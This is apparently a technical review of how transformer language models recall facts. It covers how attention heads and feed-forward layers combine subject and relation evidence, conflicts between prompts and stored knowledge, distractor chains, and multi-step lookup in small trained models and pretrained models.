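Huang and colleagues' model adds the subject and the relation before it looks anything up. A model can also look up each one separately and add the results, and Nichani and colleagues show how to do this with attention alone. One head adds 1 to the score of every answer of the relation, as in the two-head construction of Vasudeva and colleagues. The other head adds 1 to the score of every answer that belongs to the subject, instead of subtracting 1 from the rest, so only the right answer scores 2.

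This works because Nichani and colleagues assume that no answer belongs to more than one relation, as with presidents and capitals. Otherwise, answers could tie, as in the two-head construction. Asked where Jack was born, the model would give a score of 2 to both Boston, his birthplace, and New York, his workplace. Huang and colleagues' memory gives Boston 4 and New York 2 because it has a unit for the combination of Jack and Boston, which the subject and the relation both match.

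Separate lookups also let a model learn one half of the task before the other. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their model passes through a stage in which its predictions depend only on the relation. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would spread its probability over capitals in general.

The contextual recall task of Vasudeva and colleagues also has separate answer sets, but its prompts do not name the relation. In their pretraining data, each text is about one subject, and 80 filler tokens come before each attribute value. The order of the filler tokens indicates the kind of attribute, much as the words "was built in" indicate that a year will follow. The model learned to use this cue instead of inferring the kind of attribute from example answers, which is why it failed on bare example pairs.

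Fine-tuning taught the model a new way to retrieve the same facts. Vasudeva and colleagues looked at the attention heads of a simpler one-layer model, whose pretraining texts named the relation with a special token. Before fine-tuning, one head attended to the subject and another to the relation token. Afterwards, the second head attended to the example answers. The two-layer model learned to handle test prompts with no filler tokens even when its fine-tuning prompts had one to five between each subject and its value. So few filler tokens could not reliably identify the attribute, which meant the model had to use the examples.

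Because the answer sets are separate, one example answer is in principle enough to identify the relation, but accuracy rose with the first few examples and then levelled off. In Huang and colleagues' task, one subject-answer pair may fit several relations, so the model has to combine two pairs to find the right one.

Even with this advantage, the skill did not always carry over to subjects not seen in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 32 subjects, the one-layer model did worse on new subjects if it had learned about 2,048 subjects in pretraining instead of 256. Its heads also matched the theoretical construction less closely. Both versions had recalled their facts perfectly after pretraining, so testing recall did not reveal the difference. But in the two-layer model, more pretraining subjects improved the results, so the number of subjects alone can't explain the failure.

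### Adding partial evidence in pretrained models

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) report in *Summing Up The Facts* that pretrained language models also recall facts by adding contributions. They studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The model converts the residual stream at the last position into word scores almost linearly, so each component's addition to the stream contributes separately to the scores. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each attention head added to each candidate word's score, and how much of that came from the subject or from the relation.

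Some heads read mainly from the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from the relation and raised the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject was. A third group did both. The feed-forward layers at the last position also raised the scores of countries in general. Most of these contributions would not have produced the right answer alone, but "Italy" gained from both the subject and the relation, so it had the highest total score.

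The contributions from the subject do not always fit the question. When the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country, one head still raised the score of "basketball". This helps explain why the wrong answers that ranked high in the model's output included both other facts about the subject and answers to the same question about other subjects.

Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activations of the strongest relation heads to check that these heads did not depend on the subject. On average, performance did not fall. The study used a small, hand-written set of facts, and only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. The results are good evidence that the model adds up stored information, but each prompt had just one subject, so the study does not show what happens when several subjects compete for attention.

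*Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, later tested the flow of information more directly by stopping the last position from attending to the subject or to the relation. Doing this in layers 10 to 20 sharply reduced performance on both English and non-English prompts. The last position therefore needs information from both the subject and the relation, as it does in the one-layer model, though this test does not show that the model simply adds them.

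*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found a more complicated interaction in four models, using questions whose answers depend on the year. At every layer, changing the relation had a larger effect on which heads read from the subject than changing the year did. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads read from the subject confirmed that these heads helped cause the correct prediction. The relation therefore affects which facts about the subject reach the sum, as well as adding its own list of candidates. The year also influenced the answer through a second route, in which feed-forward layers near the top of the model raised the score of the answer that fitted the year.

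## When associations stored in the weights override the prompt

Attention can copy a fact from the prompt into the residual stream, where the model also adds information stored in its weights, and the two may conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 and Spain won in 2026. A model trained before the 2026 final associates the world title with Argentina, and may name Argentina as champion even if the prompt reports Spain's win.

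The model adds the copied and stored contributions to each word's score and picks the word with the highest total. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In this example, copying adds five times the attention weight on "Spain" to that word's score, the feed-forward layers always add 3 to the score of "Argentina", and no other word is a candidate.

| Attention weight on "Spain" | Score of "Spain" | Score of "Argentina" | Probability of "Spain" |
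|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |

The stored association is equally strong in all three rows. "Spain" is less likely than "Argentina" in the last row because it gets less attention, as can happen when a longer prompt spreads attention over more tokens. A stronger stored association has the same effect. At an attention weight of 0.8, raising the score of "Argentina" from 3 to 4.5 lowers the probability of "Spain" to 0.38.

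Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, prove a version of this for a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. The model can do two tasks: recall a stored answer for a subject, and copy a word from the prompt as an induction head does. A prompt that contains the cues for both tasks creates a conflict. The head in the second layer then attends to both cues and writes both answers. The stored answer wins if

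exp(C2) × C4 > exp(C1) × C3

Here C1 and C2 set the attention scores for the word to copy and the subject, and C3 and C4 set how strongly the head writes each answer. The exponentials come from the softmax. Memory and copying can therefore compete inside a single attention head.

If the larger sum wins, facts that a model has stored more firmly should override the prompt more often. Fouilhé and colleagues found some support for this. Across their 31 models, the share of memorised answers rose with model size (rank correlation 0.53). In 17 models, the share was also clearly higher for countries that are mentioned more often in ordinary text, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such pattern. Some small models followed the prompt because they had no stored answer to compete with it. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of a single book, even without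 a conflicting statement in the prompt.

### Which layers learn the association

Chen and colleagues studied how a fixed association and a copying mechanism develop in the same small model. In their training sequences, a trigger word occurs repeatedly. The next word is usually an answer that differs between sequences, but a fixed share of the time it is the same generic word in every sequence, much as "the" often follows "to". The model learned to predict the generic word within a few training steps and stored this association in its second feed-forward layer.

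A proof for a simplified model explains why. The last word of each sequence is always the trigger, so the feed-forward layer gets the same clear signal from every example. Untrained attention averages over the whole sequence, which mixes the signal with unrelated words. To learn the generic word in one training step, the feed-forward layer needs a roughly constant number of examples, while attention needs a number that grows with the vocabulary. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic word, training shifts attention towards the words that follow the trigger, and more towards the answer than towards the generic word.

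This split depends on the architecture. In a model without feed-forward layers, attention's value matrix learned both. Chen and colleagues found that the matrix stored the generic association in its smallest component (components are simple matrices that add up to the full one). They proved this for a case with two possible answers.

Chen and colleagues truncated weight matrices in feed-forward layers of the language model Pythia-1B with a method called LASER, which removes the small components of a matrix and keeps the largest. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. Neither word is in the prompt, so here a generic association had been outweighing a stored fact. They also tested 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer does come from the prompt.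 At a checkpoint after 14,000 training steps, truncation raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

These results show that the removed components helped to produce "the" on these prompts. They are weaker evidence about where the right answer comes from, because probabilities sum to 1 and suppressing one word raises the others. In the Madrid example, redistributing the probability lost by "the" and "a" proportionally would have multiplied every other word's probability by about 2.2. The probability of "Spain" rose by a factor of 3.8, so truncation did more than suppress generic words, but the additional increase could have come from changing the input to later layers. A better answer also doesn't show that the original one was an error. The full model continued with "the north of Spain", and Chen and colleagues note that ending the prompt with "in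 the country of" produces "Spain" without truncation.

### Context hijacking

Words in the prompt can also override a correct fact stored in the weights. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) calls this context hijacking. GPT-2 correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answers "Chicago" when the prompt begins with a true statement that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago.

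Researchers tested GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and two versions of Gemma on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 prompts that each come with a true and a false answer. In one test, they put "Do not think of Guam", or the equivalent for another false answer, in front of the prompt up to five times. In another, they added true sentences saying that the false answer was wrong. In both tests, the models rated the false answer above the true one on a larger share of prompts as the number of repetitions rose. Words related to the false answer, such as "France" for "French", could also make a model prefer the false answer, so copying alone does not explain the effect.

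Jiang and colleagues explain this by treating retrieval as an associative memory over latent concepts, which are hidden properties that words share. In their artificial task, each word has a set of yes-or-no properties. Most words in the prompt have nearly the same properties as a target word, and the model has to name the target. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this with equal attention to every word if the prompt is long enough. Through the value matrix, each word in the prompt raises the score of every word that differs from it in exactly one property, always by the same amount.

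For example, let three digits stand for three properties, and let the target be 000. The prompt "001, 010, 100" gives 000 three votes and gives 011, 101 and 110 two votes each. Adding 001, 010 and 111, the three words closest to 011, ties 000 and 011 at five votes each. Adding them again puts 011 ahead by eight votes to seven. Repetition changes the answer even though the prompt contains no statement that the answer is 011. The model also ignores word order, so it could not apply a word like "not" to the statement that follows.

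Jiang and colleagues observed that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could take account of "not" to some extent. Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether this depends on model size by changing "The capital of Poland is London" to "is not London", and doing the same for other countries. The change made little difference to the smallest Pythia model they tested, but reduced the share of answers taken from the prompt by 42 percentage points in the largest. At every size, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised that share substantially, to between 85% and 97%.

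### Combining the prompt with stored knowledge

Many questions require both the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generalized Associative Recall, a benchmark built around such questions. A typical prompt says that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, then ends with "So Mary has a kind of". The model has to find "dog" in the prompt and use stored knowledge to get from "dog" to "animal".

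The benchmark has 384 tasks and 4,608 examples. Half of the tasks require a word as the answer and half require a yes or no. Prompts contain three subject-answer pairs by default, plus one solved example. Ni and colleagues tested ten models, and GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 71.5%. The tasks were hardest when both steps needed stored knowledge and the sentence was negative. In one such prompt, Frida Kahlo has a biro and Meryl Streep has a telephone, and the question is what the artist does not have an object for. The answer is "communicating". All the models scored below 40% on tasks of this kind. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

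Ni and colleagues traced how attention heads in Vicuna-33B contribute to solving eight of the tasks. In the tasks that ask for a word, "predicting heads" attend to the relevant item in the prompt and retrieve its category, so the same heads both read the prompt and recall a fact. Heads earlier in the network determine where the predicting heads attend. On the hardest tasks, several of these earlier heads put less attention on the right positions.

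Forcing attention heads to attend to the right positions brought Vicuna-33B's accuracy close to that of Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, and above it on negative tasks. This shows that misdirected attention caused many of the errors, but the intervention also gives the model information, because the researchers have to know where the answer is. Replacing each head's attention weights with those of whichever head in the model came closest to the right pattern also raised accuracy, but by less. Some heads were therefore already attending to the relevant words, although choosing those heads still required knowing the answer.

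For the yes-or-no tasks, Ni and colleagues found "True heads" and "False heads", which become active on true and false statements respectively. Activating the appropriate type and switching off the other raised average accuracy by 17% in Vicuna-7B and 6% in Vicuna-33B. The heads therefore influence the models' answers, at least on the three tasks tested.

### Heads that favour the prompt or memory

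Early work on conflicts between the prompt and the weights looked for separate attention heads behind each answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found heads in Pythia-1.4B that favoured either the capital in the prompt or the memorised one, and could shift the model's answers by strengthening or weakening those heads. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reported that heads favouring the memorised answer worked mostly by suppressing the false word in the prompt rather than promoting the true one. Other researchers in 2024 used the terms "memory heads" and "context heads", which imply that each head has a fixed role.

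*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the suppressing heads respond to falsehood. Its prompts had the form "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian", followed by the same sentence without its last word. Multiplying the attention that two GPT-2 heads paid to the false word by ten raised the number of correct answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had no such effect. But when the prompt contained the true answer instead, strengthening the same two heads lowered accuracy to below 70%, so the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

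Much of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains its maker's name. With the two heads strengthened, GPT-2 was right on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the answer that some heads favoured depended on the topic. One head favoured the prompt's answer for locations and the memorised answer for languages, so its average effect was close to zero and a search based on averages would have missed it.

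The method worked less well on a newer model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that intervening on the most influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. They also found that, in GPT-2, replacing the repeated sentence with a question raised the share from 5% to about 50% without intervening on any heads, though on a somewhat different set of prompts.

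Li and colleagues found that the effect of some attention heads depended on how the prompt contradicted the model's memory. In Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the contradiction was a single sentence. The increases ranged from 0.11 to 0.18. When a coherent paragraph supported the prompt's false answer, removing two of these heads instead lowered its probability, by 0.17 and 0.13.

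The effects were also not additive. With coherent paragraphs, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best head raised it to 0.12 and on the best three to 0.24, but on the best ten only to 0.14. Removing a head changes the input to every later layer, so the remaining heads may behave differently. Head removal can therefore show that a head affected the answer in a particular prompt and model, but not that it has the same role elsewhere or that its own output contained the answer. A small effect doesn't prove that a head was uninvolved either, since other heads may compensate.

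Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of selected heads during an unmodified first run, then added scaled copies during the second. When prompts contained coherent false paragraphs, this raised Gemma's average accuracy on memorised facts from 0.2% to 73.4%. A single-run version reached 52.7%.

The combined effect of many heads may be more consistent than the role of any one of them. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) averaged the residual stream at the last position over a set of questions, first alone and then with a contradicting passage, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector in one layer of Gemma-2-9B raised the share of memorised answers from 33% to 81%, and subtracting it raised the share of answers from the passage from 53% to 65%. The same approach worked in three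 other models. Moving the residual stream along one direction can therefore change whether a model answers from memory or from the passage, though the model may not use that direction by itself to make the choice.

### When attention weakens stored recall

The World Cup example assumed that the feed-forward layers add the same amount regardless of the prompt. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found this is wrong for at least some models. They studied models that accept both text and images, using prompts that contradict a known fact about a person, building or artwork.

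When the question named its subject in text, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the contradicting statement, and the models shifted strongly towards the memorised answer. They then kept the block but reset the feed-forward outputs at the name to their values from the normal run, and most of the shift disappeared. In the normal run, attention to the prompt had therefore both supplied a rival answer and reduced what the feed-forward layers recalled. In the World Cup example, more attention to "Spain" can also lower the score of "Argentina".

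Models gave the memorised answer much more often when the question showed the subject in a picture instead of naming it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the memorised artist for 4% of artworks when the question named the work, and for 52% when it showed an image. Paraselli and colleagues suspected that the models need more layers to recognise a picture than a name, and that the feed-forward layers add the stored fact before recognition is complete. To test this, they copied the image's representation from a late layer back into the first layer, so that the model started with a subject it had already recognised. The share of memorised answers fell to near the level for text.

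## Small transformers trained among distractors: even guessing, then lookup

Facts in a prompt can compete even when the model has stored nothing about them. To study this, Guo and colleagues trained their three-layer transformer on prompts that each contained five two-step chains (A leads to B, B leads to C). Each prompt ended with the first item of one chain, and the model had to return the last item of that chain. The chains were new in every prompt, so memorising them could not help.

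This shortened prompt has two chains:

A B, D E, B C, E F, A

The commas are only for readability. The right answer is C, and F is the end of the distractor. Guo and colleagues call the first item of each pair the parent and the second the child, so B is a child in one pair and a parent in another. A chain's first pair always comes before its second, but pairs from different chains can be interleaved, as they are here.

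### Telling end items from middle items

After about 400 training steps, the model had learned that the answer was an end item, but not which one. Its second and third layers produced this partial solution.

In the second layer, every child attends equally to all the parents so far and stores a mixture of them. In the third layer, the last token attends equally to all the children. The information from each child raises that child's score and lowers the scores of the parents mixed into it. A middle item such as B is both a child and a parent, so its score is raised and lowered, while an end item's score is only raised.

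The table shows this calculation for the example. For illustration, we assume that each child adds 1 to its own score and subtracts a total of 1 from the scores of the parents so far, split equally among them.

| Item | Added as a child | Subtracted as a parent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | 2.08 | −2.08 |
| D (start) | 0 | 1.08 | −1.08 |
| B (middle) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| E (middle) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
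| C (end) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F (end) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C and F get exactly the same score. The calculation never uses the last token, so a question about D would produce the same scores. With five chains, each end item gets a probability of about 1/5, for a loss of log 5, or 1.61. Guessing among all 30 items in the vocabulary would give a loss of log 30, or 3.40, so learning the partial solution lowers the loss.

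Guo and colleagues checked the subtraction by converting what end items pass on in the third layer into scores. At step 400, an end item raised its own score by 7.14 on average. It lowered the scores of middle items that came before it by 1.55, but lowered those of middle items that came after it by only 0.02. The model had therefore learned to suppress items based on their place in the prompt, rather than suppressing particular items wherever they appeared. By step 2,000, when the model no longer guessed, the reduction for earlier middle items had grown to 4.80, so the later solution kept this part of the earlier one.

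The paper is inconsistent about what the first layer does at this stage. The main text describes each child copying its own parent, but the attention maps in the appendix show attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens. The guess would work either way, because parents and children alternate and can be told apart by position alone.

### Looking up the answer in two steps

The fully trained model first fetches the middle item, then uses that item to fetch the end item. Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism.

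| Layer | Which position attends | Where it attends | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child | The parent just before it | That parent, so B is marked with A and C with B |
| 2 | The final A | The child marked with A | B |
| 3 | The final A, which now also holds B | The child marked with B | C |

Each step after the first resembles the second half of an induction head, in which a query matches information that an earlier layer wrote. If the prompt ended in D instead, the same weights would fetch E and then F. The method is the same for any number of distracting chains, although more chains can dilute attention.

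Earlier theoretical work describes an alternative that works in the opposite direction. C would use its parent B to find the earlier B and copy A from it, and the last token would then find C through A. This also takes three layers for two steps, but it needs fewer layers for longer chains, because the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the sequential method needs one layer per step plus the first. The small model still learned the sequential method, perhaps because the alternative saves no layers on two-step chains.

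### Why the change is abrupt

The model switched from guessing to nearly perfect answers at around step 800. To find out why the change was so sudden, Guo and colleagues built a simulation with only three trainable numbers, α, β and γ, one for each step of the lookup:

w1 = exp(α) / (exp(α) + N)

w2 = exp(β·w1) / (exp(β·w1) + 2N)

w3 = exp(γ·w1·w2) / (exp(γ·w1·w2) + 2N)

Here w1 is how strongly a child copies its parent, w2 is the last token's attention to the right middle item, and w3 is the last token's attention to the right end item. N is a constant that represents the competing tokens. The loss depends only on w3, and the simulation cannot represent guessing among end items.

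The delay follows from the formulas. If all three numbers start at zero, changing α or β has no effect on the loss, because γ multiplies both w1 and w2 in the last formula. The loss has a slope only in γ, and that slope is small because w1 and w2 are both small. Once γ is above zero, changing α or β also affects the loss, and increasing any of the three numbers strengthens the effect of the others. In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly as all three numbers rose together.

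Guo and colleagues conclude that learning to guess caused the slow early progress, which disappeared from the simulation, and that learning to look up the answer caused the sudden drop, which remained. The second conclusion is better supported, because the simulation shows that the lookup mechanism can produce a sudden drop without guessing. But the simulation is a separate model with the mechanism built in, so it cannot show whether guessing speeds up or delays lookup in the transformer. Testing this would require blocking the guess while the transformer trains.

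Small transformers often learn this way. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, a study of tasks such as adding up the numbers in a moving window, also found that models learn a partial solution while the loss is nearly flat, then improve suddenly.

Huang and colleagues' one-layer model also breaks a tie when it escapes its saddle point, and its progress is also slow because the benefit of one change depends on another. But that model breaks the tie by giving more weight to one position, selected by chance, in every prompt. Here the favored chain depends on the question, because the query matches the content of one chain. Attending to the wrong chain would raise the loss, so training has only one good direction. The simulation also starts on a slight slope, so it needs no random perturbation to leave its starting point.

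### A shortcut that survives the lookup

Transformers can also learn partial solutions other than even guessing. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model on short programs with lines such as k = 2, j = k and w = j. The model has to give the value of the variable named on the last line, which can be up to four steps from its number. Other chains of assignments are distractors, and some branch off from the correct one.

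For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer was a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it began to favour numbers on the first two lines, where long chains often begin. When the answer was on the first line, the model was right more than 90% of the time. It learned systematic lookup much later, and its accuracy passed 99.9% by the end of training.

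Wu and colleagues traced the lookup with interchange interventions. They made a second version of each program with a different number at the start of the right chain, then copied activations from it into the model's run on the original. If this changed the answer to the new number, the copied activation carried the value. In programs that the shortcut could not solve, the value moved along the chain from line to line in layers 6 to 9, and then heads in the last layer passed it to the output. In four-step chains, the interventions traced the value only part of the way, so the account of those chains is incomplete.

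The value moves towards the question here, whereas in Guo and colleagues' model only the last token retrieves information after the first layer. The order of the facts probably explains the difference. In the programs, the number comes first, so each later line can pick it up. In the two-step chains, C comes after the first B, so that B cannot pick it up because tokens cannot attend to later ones.

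The fully trained model also kept using the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually sent the number to the end of the prompt in an early layer, without tracing the chain. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model looks up every answer.

### Even guessing in Llama 2

Guo and colleagues tested whether a pretrained language model behaves as their small model did before its jump. They used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, and six prompt templates on topics such as family relations, geography and biology, with invented names for places and species. Adding one distracting chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half on every topic. With more distractors, the right answer remained about as likely as each wrong end item.

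They predicted that fine-tuning would make the model switch to lookup, and that the switch would carry over to prompts with more chains. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, Llama 2 gave the right answer a high probability even when a prompt had five chains in total.

These tests show that the two models behave alike, but the mechanisms behind that behavior could still differ. The probabilities are averages over prompts with randomly ordered chains. With two chains, a model that always chose the last one with full confidence would also give the right answer an average probability of one half. Transformers can learn such position rules, as Wu and colleagues' model did. Even if Llama 2 does divide its probability evenly within each prompt, any mechanism that finds the end items but can't identify the right chain would produce that result.

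The fine-tuning test is stronger evidence, because the prediction came before the result and a rule that fits only two chains would have failed. But the alternative method, in which the end item retrieves the start, would also work with five chains. To distinguish the two methods, researchers would have to check whether the middle item reaches the last position, and whether replacing it there with another chain's middle item changes the answer.

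Other models already differed from Llama 2. All gave similar results with one distractor, but with more distractors, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave the right answer a higher probability and OLMo-7B a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the first two are close to the sudden change. An increase is hard to reconcile with pure even guessing, since the probability would then fall from 1/2 with two chains to 1/5 with five.

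### Newer models and longer chains

Later models can do several such steps without writing out any reasoning, so failure at two steps is not a general limit of transformers. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with lookup tables in the prompt, where the result of one lookup is the item to find in the next. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step problem correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Repetition may help because tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first, whatever order the information comes in.

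Distractors in ordinary text still cause errors. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) rewrote the supporting paragraphs for questions that need two to four steps around invented facts, so that models could not answer from memory. For each step, it added a distracting chain that departs from the right chain at that step and ends in an answer of the same type. The distractors lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 24.8% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.9% to 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

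The second drop may be larger than that. Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini's score with distractors as 44.3%, and its scores for two, three and four steps are all below 45.2%, so the overall score can't be 47.7%. A score of 44.3% makes the drop 6.6 points instead of 3.1. Either drop is far smaller than even guessing would cause. But the distracting chains use different relations from the right chain, so a model can reject them by reading the question carefully, which was impossible in Guo and colleagues' prompts.

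Accuracy also fell on longer chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 43.5% of two-step questions exactly right and 31.1% of four-step ones. Longer questions also come with more distractors, so the drop could be due to the extra steps, the extra distractors, or both.

### Matching by content and by position

The sequential query mechanism combines positional and symbolic attention. In the first layer, each child attends to the token before it, whatever that token is. In the other two layers, the last token attends to the child with the matching mark, regardless of its position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds by shuffling the earlier tokens of a prompt. A head is positional if its score for each position stays the same, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. Perfectly even attention meets both definitions, so a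 model that guesses evenly is not yet distinctly positional or symbolic.

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, 2026) trained the same 12-layer architecture, with one head per layer, on two versions of a task with one to four steps. In the number version, each number says how many places to go back. In the letter version, each token is a pair of characters, and the second character of one pair is the first character of the next, so KG leads back to GD and GD to D2. The model needed both positional and symbolic heads for the number version but only symbolic heads for the letter version. In Guo and colleagues' task, parent and child are separate tokens, so their model needs a positional first layer to link the two before it can match them.

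Accuracy peaked once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times as long as those in training, while the number model barely generalized to longer sequences.

Urrutia and colleagues explain this with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. In the positional head they construct, the score depends only on the angle between the query and key. If n positions share one full turn, the highest score can exceed the next highest by at most about 2π²/n², which is 0.019 for 32 tokens and 0.002 for 100. Their symbolic head compares letters, so its margin need not shrink with length if the rotation is slow enough. These are upper limits for two hand-built heads, and dilution affects both kinds of head.

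Tests on commercial models fit the prediction. On one-step versions of the tasks at length 32, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all without extended reasoning, scored above 88% on letters and below 50% on numbers. At length 100, they scored above 65% on letters and below 10% on numbers. As with Llama 2, the resemblance is only in behaviour, and counting back many places may be hard for other reasons. Even so, current models can still be much worse at finding an item by its distance than by its content.

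### When the second fact is in the weights

Two-step lookup is harder when the facts are not in the prompt. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts, along with two-step questions that combined 95% of them. The model learned the other 5% only as single facts. It memorised all of these and could later use one as the first step of a new question, but almost never as the second.

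By layer 5, the model had found the middle item. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but they had not learned to do this from training on single facts, where the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues supported this by showing that a linear formula could predict the final activation from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions.

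They then trained a version that passes its activations through the same layers twice, so both steps can use the layers that store the facts. It was 97% accurate when only the second fact was new to two-step questions and 84% accurate when both were. On questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts, it was 79% and 66% accurate.

*How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* also found that success on the second step depends on which combinations the model has seen in training. This problem is largely absent for facts in a prompt, because every layer can read them through attention. A layer still has to learn the matching operation, but it does not need its own stored copy of each fact.

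### Finding a sequence and continuing it

Answers often consist of several tokens, and a model may produce the first one differently from the rest. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts that switch back and forth between several sequences of vectors. Each sequence follows its own rule, a fixed rotation or reflection that turns one vector into the next. A label marks where a sequence starts or resumes, and the labels change from prompt to prompt.

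When a sequence resumes, the model has to use the label to find it and predict the first vector. To predict the second, it can also use the first vector, which reveals which sequence has resumed. The model learned to predict the second vector long before the first. With five sequences in the prompt, its predictions of the first vector began to improve only after about 25 million training examples, and then improved abruptly.

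To test what each prediction relies on, Daniels and colleagues replaced the label with that of another sequence in the prompt. The first prediction became much worse, but later ones hardly changed. In another test, they made all the sequences resume with the same vector. The first prediction was still good, because every sequence led to the same vector. The second failed, although the label still identified the right sequence. The model had learned to use labels to find a sequence but not to continue it.

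The separation was not complete. Late in training, a label that had not appeared in the prompt before also disrupted later predictions, as if a new sequence had begun. But when the researchers removed as many connections as they could while preserving each skill, 200 connections remained for the first prediction and 40 for the second, with none in common. They tested only one arrangement of sequences, so the two sets may overlap in others.

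A similar gap appears in a language model. Daniels and colleagues prompted training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B with two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, labelled only "X:" and "Y:", followed by a new sentence. Accuracy on the first token of the translation rose suddenly at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token, given the first, was higher and rose more gradually. Replacing the labels with "English:" and "Spanish:" closed the gap, so the earlier checkpoints could already start a translation but failed to infer the task from the examples.

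If language models also divide recall from a prompt in this way, an early mistake could be hard to correct. If the first token were wrong, the mechanism for continuing would complete the wrong answer from that token, even if the question still identified the right one.

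## Small transformers trained on two values for one fact

So far the distractors have been facts about other items. In the blood pressure example, the distractor is an older value of the same item, and deployed models sometimes return it. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers to give an item's current value, using documents in which either of two rules always gives the right answer. They then tested which rule each model had learned.

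### Latest and rarest

Here is a short document in the style of their training data, with ordinary words in place of their arbitrary tokens:

Ann's city is Oslo. Bob's pet is a cat. Ann's city is Oslo. Ann's city is Oslo. Ann's city is Rome. Eve's job is nursing. What is Ann's city?

The answer is Rome. A model can find it by taking the latest value for Ann's city or by taking the rarest value, which works because Rome occurs once and Oslo three times. The two rules agree in every training document if ties between equally rare values go to the later one. Simpler rules fail here because the first value and the most frequent value for Ann's city are both Oslo, and the last value in the whole document is nursing.

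The real documents contain 45 to 55 statements about many items. Liao and Liang varied the intended number of copies of the old value (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16) and the number of statements between the update and the question (from 1–3 up to 8–24). In each of the 25 resulting settings, they trained three transformers with different random seeds, each with eight layers and 26 million parameters. Every run used about four million newly generated documents, so memorising facts could not help. All 75 models answered at least 99.9% of questions correctly on new documents of the same kind.

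### Swapping the counts

To separate the rules, Liao and Liang kept the first copy of the old value and changed the other copies to the new value:

Ann's city is Oslo. Bob's pet is a cat. Ann's city is Rome. Ann's city is Rome. Ann's city is Rome. Eve's job is nursing. What is Ann's city?

The latest value is still Rome, so the right answer has not changed, but the rarest value is now Oslo. The test compares the log-odds of the old value before and after the edit:

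shift = log(p(Oslo) / p(Rome)) after the edit − log(p(Oslo) / p(Rome)) before the edit

A model that favors the rarer value should have a positive shift, and one that uses only the order of the statements should have a shift of zero. A negative shift means that the extra copies of Rome made Rome more likely, as in a majority vote.

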